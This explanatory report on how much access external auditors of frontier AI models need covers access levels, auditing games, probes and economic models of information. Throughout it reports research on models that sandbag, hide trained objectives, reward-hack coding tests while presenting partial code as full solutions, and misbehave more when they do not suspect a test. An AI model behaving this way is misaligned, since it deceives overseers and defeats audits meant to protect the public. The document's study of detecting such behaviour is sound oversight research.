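# Who benefits from deeper access for external auditors of AI models?

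## What is deeper access, and what would it mean to benefit from it?

An external audit of an AI model is a test of the model, or a check on its developer's claims about it, by people outside the company that trained it. Most debate about these audits concerns frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and run on their own servers. An auditor may want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether a determined attacker could get past its filters. How much the auditor can find out depends heavily on what it is allowed to see, which the developer decides unless a law requires more access.

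Few organisations do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names four private ones (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nine countries and the European Union now work together on methods for testing advanced AI, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). Demand for external auditors is growing. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

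*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "external" only for auditors hired by the organisation they audit, and "third-party" for those who are not, such as regulators and journalists. Writers on frontier models mostly ignore this distinction, so an "external auditor" may be either.

Regulators, businesses that buy AI services, insurers, investors and the wider public act on the results of an audit, but they rarely do the testing themselves. The developer is often a client for the audit as well. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that outsiders can help to confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and fill gaps in expertise.

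An audit may give its audience a fact or a judgement. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, distinguishes auditors who generate facts, for example by testing a model for dangerous capabilities, from those who analyse existing evidence. METR did the latter when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Readers had to take METR's conclusion partly on trust because some of the evidence stayed private.

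Outsiders have to trust somebody, because the developer knows much more about the model than they do. The developer chose the training data, kept the intermediate versions of the model, and ran its own tests, including the ones that went badly. It can also read the usage logs or ask the engineer who built a given part. Outsiders have the finished product, with its filters on, and the system card, a document in which the developer describes the model's properties and risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers of such documents often cannot tell under what conditions the developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

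Current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a similar complaint in an open letter in June 2024. They wrote that the companies have "substantial non-public information" about their systems' capabilities, safeguards and risks, and no obligation to share any of it with civil society. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) quotes the letter at length.

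Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. The asymmetry can also run the other way, because a developer can be wrong about its own model. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

### Four kinds of access

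The usual terms for auditors' access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). The paper borrows "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from software testing and adds "outside-the-box".

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Even this is valuable before release, because the auditor can discover dangers that nobody could find from the developer's announcements, while the developer can still withhold the model. For example, the auditor might find that the model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent.

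Grey-box access adds some intermediate quantities, typically probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing one. Suppose a model, faced with a multiple-choice question, picks the harmful option once in 10,000 times. If users asked the question a million times a day, the model would give the harmful answer about 100 times a day. A black-box auditor who asks it 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the harmful answer (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). A grey-box auditor can read its probability from a single run.

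White-box access lets the auditor retrain the model and work with its weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the values it computes as it processes an input. Among other things, the auditor can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change to the input or the weights would move the output towards a forbidden answer. The auditor can use them to find a prompt that breaks the safeguards, while a grey-box auditor has to rely on trial and error. The developer doesn't have to hand over a copy of the model for any of this. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" white-box arrangement in which auditors run whatever computations they like through an interface while the weights stay with the developer.

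Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results and staff. An auditor with the training data can check whether it included the test questions, in which case a good score may reflect memory more than skill. An auditor with only the weights cannot make that check. Outside-the-box access is therefore separate from the other three kinds of access, not a level above them. A developer could share these materials without giving access to the model, or the reverse.

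Researchers don't always agree on which category a kind of access belongs to. One example is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, for instance to check whether it has a hidden dangerous skill. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as grey-box unless the auditor can also set the training objective. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning outside the box. The classifications differ even though Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers. A reader who knows only that an auditor had "grey-box access" therefore can't tell whether the auditor could fine-tune the model.

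In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) divide access into numbered levels. Level zero is the model's output, and level one adds the probabilities. Each further level adds another of the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of its computation, starting with the one nearest the output. They also vary how many queries the auditor may send and how much computing power it has, because access is of little use to an auditor without the resources to exploit it.

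Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs, though perhaps less than it seems. Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the minimum because a model's responses to queries are undoubtedly its own behaviour, the same test works on systems of any design, and the developer reveals no trade secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that a model has far too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors rely on hunches about which to try and miss failures such as backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. But Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests have blind spots, and they focus largely on audits that must work cheaply across many systems, such as New York City's bias audits of hiring software. Those audits are a different task from looking for a rare and catastrophic failure in one frontier model.

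### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that an auditor needs and a developer can grant or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time.

They divide information into four groups (training data, the set-up in which the model will run, internal tests, and safeguards) and grade the disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal tests, minimal disclosure may be only an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that something is true. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Substantial disclosure would include the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure would include the full reports and transcripts.

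An auditor with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious flaws, using tools it already has. With more time, it can design tests for that particular model and repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. But the developer has to supervise the longer audit and may have to delay a release. The model may also change so much in the meantime that the auditor ends up having tested a different one.

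From these parts Charnock and colleagues build three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: queries, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Grey-box: word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, fine-tuning on the auditor's data | White-box: all activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the auditor's own objective |
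| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change, or a release that hangs on the result |

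The levels are an attempt to define "appropriate" access for external auditors. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, calls for such access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and they say that others may read the code differently. Matching the levels to these standards also ties the lower ones to what developers have already done. Level 2, for example, requires no more disclosure about training data than Level 1, apparently because the researchers knew of no frontier developer that had disclosed more. A level therefore does not necessarily describe the access an auditor needs to reach a sound conclusion.

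More of one kind of access does not reliably make up for too little of another. A thousand pages of documentation are little help to an auditor who has five days, and a backdoor remains very hard to find by querying the model, even for someone with the full dataset. Charnock and colleagues do accept that one kind can make up for a little of another. Word probabilities, for example, let an auditor get a statistically firm result from fewer runs, which saves time.

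### What auditors usually got

Most audits up to early 2026 were too short to reach Level 1. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most auditors had only black-box access, often the same as any paying user's, and rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Auditors also faced tight query limits, and sometimes the model changed partway through the test. Casper and colleagues had described much the same black-box access in January 2024.

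A few auditors got more access. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of, among private auditors and government institutes, was a mixture of the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, some internal documents, attestations and one staff interview. The British and American institutes also saw details of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, including known weaknesses. But according to Charnock and colleagues, no external auditor had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began giving some auditors access to their offices and internal systems.

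### What counts as a benefit

Auditors, developers and the audit's audience each have their own interests, so deeper access that benefits one does not necessarily benefit the others. Most writing about access starts from what auditors need.

An auditor benefits from deeper access if it produces fewer false negatives (audits that report no problem where there is one) and fewer false alarms, and if it can report what it finds. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as the ability to exercise one's own judgement on methods and results and to communicate the findings, free of undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Taking part in an evaluation does not by itself mean an auditor benefits. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, for example, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing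 and prepared test data in Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

A developer can also give auditors access but restrict what they publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, certain contracts can bar auditors from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and the information a developer considers confidential can include some of what readers need to judge the risk. Access also brings auditors fees and prestige, but these are a poor measure of benefit because careless auditors receive them as readily as careful ones.

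The developer benefits if it learns of flaws that it can fix, if others believe its safety claims, or if it escapes stricter rules. Developers already hope for lighter rules. Maggie Eastland's Bloomberg article, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading developers accepted outside audits. The accord has no legal force and, by her account, seeks to sidestep new government rules. Of these benefits, only fixing flaws requires the audit to be right. A developer can win over customers or legislators with an audit that missed a problem, at least until the problem becomes apparent.

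The audience benefits if it makes better decisions, for example if an insurer charges a price that fits the risk or a regulator delays a release that should be delayed. Greater confidence alone is not a benefit. If deeper access makes a report more persuasive but no more accurate, the audience may be worse off than with a shallow audit that it would have trusted less.

Suppose a hospital is considering a model to draft prescriptions. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that the model has a serious flaw, and will buy only if that chance falls below 10 per cent. A week of black-box testing would catch such a flaw half the time. If the auditor reports no problem, the chance falls to 11 per cent (0.10 divided by 0.90), and the hospital does not buy. An auditor with white-box access and two months would catch the flaw nine times in ten. If that auditor reports no problem, the chance falls to about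 2 per cent (0.02 divided by 0.82), and the hospital buys. If the auditor finds the flaw, it publishes the finding, and the developer repairs the model and sells it a little later. Deeper access has helped the auditor find and report more, the developer make the sale, and the hospital get a safer model.

Suppose the contract also lets the developer remove anything it considers confidential from the report, and the developer removes every serious flaw without fixing any. The report is then clean whether or not there is a flaw. The hospital knows about the white-box access but not the clause, so it believes the chance of a flaw is 2 per cent when it is still 20, and it buys at twice the risk it was willing to accept. The developer gains a sale at the hospital's expense, and the auditor has a finding it cannot use. A clean report from a week of black-box testing would not have persuaded the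 hospital to buy.

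## How much more can an auditor find with deeper access?

A black-box test can show that a model has a flaw, but not that it has none, because an auditor who finds no failures has learned only that the prompts they tried didn't cause one. Casper and colleagues based much of their case for deeper access on this limitation.

Black-box tests also give auditors little information about why a system responds as it does. If an auditor asks how to make a poison and gets a refusal, it can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer, so it doesn't know what would happen if someone got past the filter. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably solve this problem, because language models' explanations often don't match the computation behind their answers.

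Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate what white-box access adds. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model shifts its answers to suit the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers for as long as its budget lasts. With white-box access, it can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them in any conversation. This is evidence that the flaw is absent, but not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

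Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, replied in a post on her blog mathbabe, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She accepts that black-box tests don't locate causes but denies that this is a weakness. In her view, an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong. An auditor who shows that a health-care algorithm treats black patients badly has done that job, and the engineers can work out why. She argues that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones they could fix. She also says she doesn't have to guess which inputs might cause trouble, because she gets all the historical data she can and checks how the system treated real people.

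O'Neil's argument is strong for harms that show up as a pattern in the results, such as discrimination. If the results are consistently fair, it hardly matters how the system reached them. But an unreleased model has no history to check, and a single answer that helps someone build a weapon could be a disaster even if the model's record was spotless until then. Her method also isn't purely black-box, because the historical records often come from the company that runs the system, which makes them a form of outside-the-box access. She and Casper's group both need the company to provide some kind of access, and they disagree mainly about which kind.

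### Two auditing games

Researchers can test these claims by planting a flaw in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded it, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues add that the team that failed could only query the model, while the successful teams had access to its weights and training data.

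This result favours deeper access, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have failed for other reasons. The other teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game whether either would have been enough alone.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem for auditors. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. A model that sandbagged on a test of hacking skill might be released with weaker safeguards than it needs. The researchers, many of them from the UK AI Security Institute, built five models for a trial game and five for the main one. In each set, two models sandbagged and three were harmless. An audit team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

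In the trial, the team had 40 person-hours and used only black-box methods, reading transcripts and varying prompts. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other, and accused none of the harmless models.

The models in the main game were much harder to tell apart. The team now had 160 person-hours and the models' weights, but could not yet retrain them. It judged one model in five correctly. It was more than 90 per cent sure that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and it named a real sandbagger, Cedar, as the only model fit to deploy. One of the harmless models was a copy of a small model that the team knew and trusted, with inactive layers added to make it look larger. The team put the chance that this copy was sandbagging at 95 per cent, partly because it had expected a bigger model to do better.

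The team had relied mostly on black-box methods, but it had also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise deception. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tests, but they also gave false alarms on other models. The team had no good way to tell which readings to believe, so it largely ignored them and gained almost nothing from having the right evidence.

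The team then got 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models. It fine-tuned models on a single correct answer to a test and watched for a jump in the score. One example can rarely teach a model a new skill, but it can bring out a skill the model already has. The team's estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. It never tried the method on the one test where Oak, the other sandbagger, underperformed. An analysis after the game found that a single example would have raised Oak's score on that test by 35 percentage points.

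Harmless models sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 points on a science test, so a jump in the score didn't prove sandbagging. Getting a model to show its full ability was easier than proving that it had been sandbagging, and an auditor who only wants to know what the model can do doesn't need that proof.

After the game, when they knew the answers, the researchers tried several more white-box methods. They trained probes specifically on sandbagging, added random noise to the weights, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label. Some of these methods looked promising, but the researchers found no strong evidence that any of them would have won the game.

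Ten models and one audit team are too few to estimate detection rates. Still, permission to retrain the models helped the auditors far more than permission to look inside them, so auditors may need to ask for something more specific than "white-box access". The game also shows that false alarms from unreliable tools hurt both the developer of a harmless model, who may have to delay its release, and the customers who would have used it.

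### Looking inside, or asking better questions

Human audit teams are scarce, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to disclose them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each run, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

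The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could do only what an ordinary chat interface allows. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied fragments of text, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. An auditor could use this tool without seeing weights or activations, but only if the developer allowed more flexible queries than a chat window does.

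White-box tools did less well overall. They raised the success rate on one group of easier models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the models trained hardest not to confess. A tool that steered the models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

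The agent itself caused some of the failures. One model it audited would respond to an impossible programming problem by writing code that worked only for the test cases and presenting it as a full solution. A white-box tool picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might have followed the clue.

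An auditor who finds a flaw with a white-box tool might also have found it just by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate what such tools reveal from what asking reveals. They trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a particular car. A third of the models could explain their rule truthfully, a third had no training in explaining it, and a third gave a false explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and then predicted others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

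| What the agent saw | Truthful explanations | No training to explain | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Ten decisions and the best white-box tool | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |

The best white-box tool estimated how much each fact about the car had affected the decision. It helped in all three cases, but a truthful explanation helped more. Other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, did not reliably help. The best tool helped most when the agent had little other evidence. When the agent had three decisions instead of ten, the tool's advantage over the decisions alone grew to about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a false one.

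Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what white-box access can add. Let D be the queries and answers that the auditor already has, V the model's explanation, W the output of a white-box tool, X a new input, and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve in predicting Y, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W narrows down Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If the tool adds nothing new, I is zero and so is the gain. Otherwise the limit is loose, because it allows a gain of 5 percentage points from less than a hundredth of the information in a coin toss. The zero on the left means that extra information can never hurt an ideal auditor, who ignores whatever is useless. The agent in AuditBench was not ideal, so honesty steering could leave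 it worse off.

A model's own words made a similar difference in a medical setting. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) had an AI agent audit 163 models with planted biases, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. Black-box audits went better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools improved the results further for the racial bias, but honesty steering again made results worse for a bias about age. How easily tools found a flaw was also linked to how researchers had trained it into the model, so results from planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident.

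Other results are also mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which develops probes for deception, lists several tasks on which probes matched or beat black-box monitors, but it also lists AuditBench, where white-box methods failed to help. On this evidence, white-box tools help an auditor most when the model's own account is missing or false. Casper's group worries about this situation, but even there the gains have often been only a few points.

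### An exchange rate between access, data and computing power

An auditor who can't get deeper access might still get more queries or computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how far access, queries and computing power can substitute for one another.

They simulated the auditor with a probe that receives whatever an auditor would see and predicts the answer to the audit question. They varied the level of access, the number of queries (data) and the size of the probe (computing power), then trained probes many times for each combination and recorded their scores. Connecting combinations with equal scores gives level curves, like the contour lines on a map. If one curve passes through both "much access, little data" and "little access, much data", the auditor can trade access for data, and the slope of the curve is the exchange rate. If more of a resource never improves the score, that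 resource is useless for the task.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers whose average predictions differed between groups by varying amounts. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. O'Neil would have predicted this, because the gap between groups is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

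Another task was to detect a developer who passes off the model's response to one query as its response to another. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, AUROC stayed near 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input another 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the predictions, so an auditor with predictions alone could not make up for the missing access in this task by collecting more data.

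To study lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on conversations in which the model was instructed either to be truthful or to deceive. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.92, so access to one layer helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98. Nearly all the benefit of hidden layers came from the one closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times as large raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

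The trade-off between data and access differed between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for a lack of access to the hidden layers. A rule on access that suits one model may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

All these scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. On new kinds of lie, the average for probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model changes its usual answer because the request seems harmful, the probes did no better than chance. Extra transcripts usually made the scores on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had adapted to quirks of the lies they were trained on. An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model will lie, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to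 a real audit than 0.98.

Auditors and developers could use the exchange rate to negotiate access. A developer that wants to keep its hidden layers private could offer more queries instead, and for a fairness audit the auditor would lose little by accepting. But an auditor can't work out the rate during a real audit, because measuring it requires full access and known correct answers. Two of the three tasks also used tiny classifiers with five inputs, which are far simpler than a frontier model. The experiments didn't test access to fine-tuning or training data, and that access may explain the difference in results in the auditing games.

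### Models that recognise a test

These methods are of limited use if the model behaves differently in an audit than in deployment. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, makes this a practical problem. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that auditors should now assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. A black-box auditor can't distinguish a model that behaves well because it suspects a test from one that always behaves well.

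Some of the evidence comes from an experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of a model called o3. When they removed passages where the model speculated about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. In its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found awareness of being tested in 0.8 per cent of cases from the written reasoning, but in 6.5 per cent from the activations. Using another tool, which turns activations into sentences, it found signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time in a model that had never mentioned a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness in two of its models, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

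Apollo Research asks that auditors get at least the model's unedited reasoning, permission to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and the activations. If a developer can suppress the model's awareness of being tested in its own tests, external auditors should be able to do so too. More generally, they should have whatever access the developer's internal testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the auditors don't need it.

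Apollo Research carries out this kind of audit and would gain from deeper access, but the figures support much of its case. Different figures support different requests, though. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which goes beyond ordinary black-box access but doesn't involve activations. The argument for access to activations rests mainly on results that Anthropic's own staff produced.

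An auditor with access to activations could also check whether a model can tell tests from real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) suggests training probes to make this distinction from the activations behind the model's decisions. If the probes consistently beat chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests, even if no auditor has caught it doing so. The model may not use that information, and could answer as usual even when it detects that a prompt looks artificial. But the auditor would know to trust a clean result less, and could warn the people relying on it.

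### Examining the training run

Testing usually starts when a model is finished or nearly finished. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders also examine the later stages of training. The proposal is meant to address scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. A finished model might pass every test if it schemed carefully and nobody could follow its reasoning, but an earlier version might have been easier to catch.

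In the simplest kind of assessment, the auditor would test intermediate versions of the model, either by sending tests to the developer to run or by querying the versions directly. Direct queries are more useful because the auditor can follow up on what it finds.

An auditor could also inspect the training data and the tasks the model practised on. Tests can show that a model misbehaves in an artificial scenario, but the auditor needs the data to find out whether training rewarded the misbehaviour. The data may also show whether the cause was a single faulty dataset, which the developer can replace, or a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks, which is much harder to remove. Casper and colleagues describe a precedent in which researchers examined widely used public datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

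Apollo Research also wants auditors to review a record of the warning signs that the developer saw during training and what it did about each. Each correction may be reasonable, but enough of them may remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. An auditor with access only to the finished model couldn't tell whether this had happened.

Apollo Research, which intends to offer such assessments, says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training than afterwards. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside an experiment, so nobody knows how best to test for one. Auditors would need working methods to justify deeper access, but they can't develop those methods without it. The proposal still has a practical advantage for developers, because the assessment could run alongside training and would not have to delay the release.

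### Which questions need which access

O'Neil and Casper's group are each right about some audits. What access an auditor needs depends on what it is trying to find out.

| Audit question | Access that helps most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat groups of people differently? | Many queries, or records of past decisions | Harms too rare to show up in the records |
| What can the model do if someone works hard to bring it out? | Fine-tuning | The auditor needs a good example answer for each kind of task |
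| Does the model have a hidden aim or bias? | Flexible queries, then white-box tools and training data if its explanations are missing or false | False alarms |
| Are the answers that the auditor receives really the model's answers to its queries? | Raw scores and hidden layers | Tested only on very small models |
| Does the model behave differently when it suspects a test? | Its written reasoning, permission to edit it, and activations | A model may recognise a test without acting on it |
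| Where did a flaw come from? | Training data, earlier versions of the model, and the developer's records | No established method for scheming |

An auditor with a few weeks can't pursue all of these questions, so it has to choose what access to ask for. For a fairness audit, it would do better to ask for more queries or records rather than activations. If a release depends on whether the model has a dangerous skill, the auditor should get permission to fine-tune the model and set aside enough time to do so on every test that matters. The audit team in the sandbagging game had the access it needed to catch Oak, but spent its time on other tests.

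## In theory, who gains when the auditor is allowed to see more?

An auditor finding more may not benefit everyone, because the developer may have picked the test or the audience may have been ready to trust the model anyway. Economists have worked out who gains from information in situations like these, but they mostly studied sellers, lenders and courts, and AI audits only partly meet their assumptions.

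The following example, constructed for illustration, fits several of their theories. An audience, say a regulator, has to approve or refuse an AI model. It gains 1 by approving a safe model, loses 9 by approving an unsafe one, and gets 0 by refusing. If p is the chance that the model is safe, approval is worth on average

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

to the audience, so it approves only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the model is safe. The developer wants approval either way.

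### A lone decision-maker

Suppose for now that the audience does the audit itself and that nobody reacts to what the audience does. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied when one source of evidence is better than another for every possible decision. He used "experiment" to mean anything that produces results with known probabilities in each state of the world. An audit is an experiment in this sense if the audience knows how often it gives a clean report on a safe model and how often on an unsafe one. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one experiment is at least as informative as another if everyone who updates their beliefs by the laws of probability can expect to do at least as well with it.

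Nobody could check every possible decision, but Blackwell's theorem offers a shortcut. Write each experiment as a table of probabilities, with a row for each state of the world and a column for each result. Experiment P is at least as informative as experiment Q exactly when

Q = PM

for some table M that turns each result of P into a result of Q with fixed probabilities, whatever the true state. Economists call this garbling. Take one audit that catches nine in ten unsafe models and another that catches half of them, neither of which ever raises a false alarm. Anyone with the first auditor's reports could imitate the second auditor by turning four in every nine warnings, picked at random, into clean reports. The first audit is therefore more informative.

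Half of the theorem is easy. Someone who has P can garble it themselves, and so can copy any strategy that works with Q. The harder half is that if no such M exists, somebody facing some decision would rather have Q. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two states, which is enough for "safe" and "unsafe". *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives a proof for any finite number of states.

The encyclopaedia article *Blackwell's informativeness theorem* notes that most pairs of experiments can't be ranked. Suppose a deep audit catches nine in ten unsafe models but also flags 30 per cent of safe ones, while a shallow audit catches half and flags no safe ones. An audience that starts out 80 per cent sure the model is safe gets 0.38 on average from the deep audit and 0 from the shallow one, because even a clean report from the shallow audit leaves it just short of 90 per cent sure. An audience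 that starts out 95 per cent sure gets 0.62 from the deep audit and about 0.73 from the shallow one. The more trusting audience has more to lose from false alarms, like those in the sandbagging game.

An auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test, and the two together are at least as informative as either alone. In that sense, deeper access can't hurt a lone decision-maker. But an auditor with only three weeks has to give up one test to run another, so deeper access can leave them worse off.

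The bigger difficulty is that an AI audit involves more than one party. The audience sees a report, and every step between the auditor's findings and that report, including redaction, is a kind of garbling. Redaction can therefore only reduce what an ideal audience gets from the audit. An audience that knows about the redaction can at least discount for it, which the hospital in the earlier example could not do. The developer may also behave differently because it expects an audit, which makes the problem what economists call an inspection game.

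### The developer picks the test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone can sway a fully rational audience just by choosing what evidence it will see. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate but has to report the outcome in full. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent, even though she knows why the prosecutor chose that investigation.

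The approval example works the same way. In the table, "full access" means an audit that always gets the right answer, though no real level of access can guarantee that.

| Audience's starting belief that the model is safe | Evidence | Chance of approval | Chance of approving an unsafe model | Audience's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | The developer's best test | 89% | 9% | 0 |
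| 80% | Full access | 80% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 95% | None (the developer's best choice) | 100% | 5% | 0.50 |
| 95% | Full access | 95% | 0% | 0.95 |

If the audience starts out 80 per cent sure that a model is safe, the developer's best test passes every safe model and four in nine unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 80 safe ones and about 9 unsafe ones pass, so a pass leaves the audience 90 per cent sure, which is just enough for approval. The developer can't do better, because the audience's beliefs after the test have to average out to its starting belief. If the audience approves a share s of the time, and is at least 90 per cent sure whenever it does, then 0.9s can't exceed 0.8, so s can't exceed about 89 per cent.

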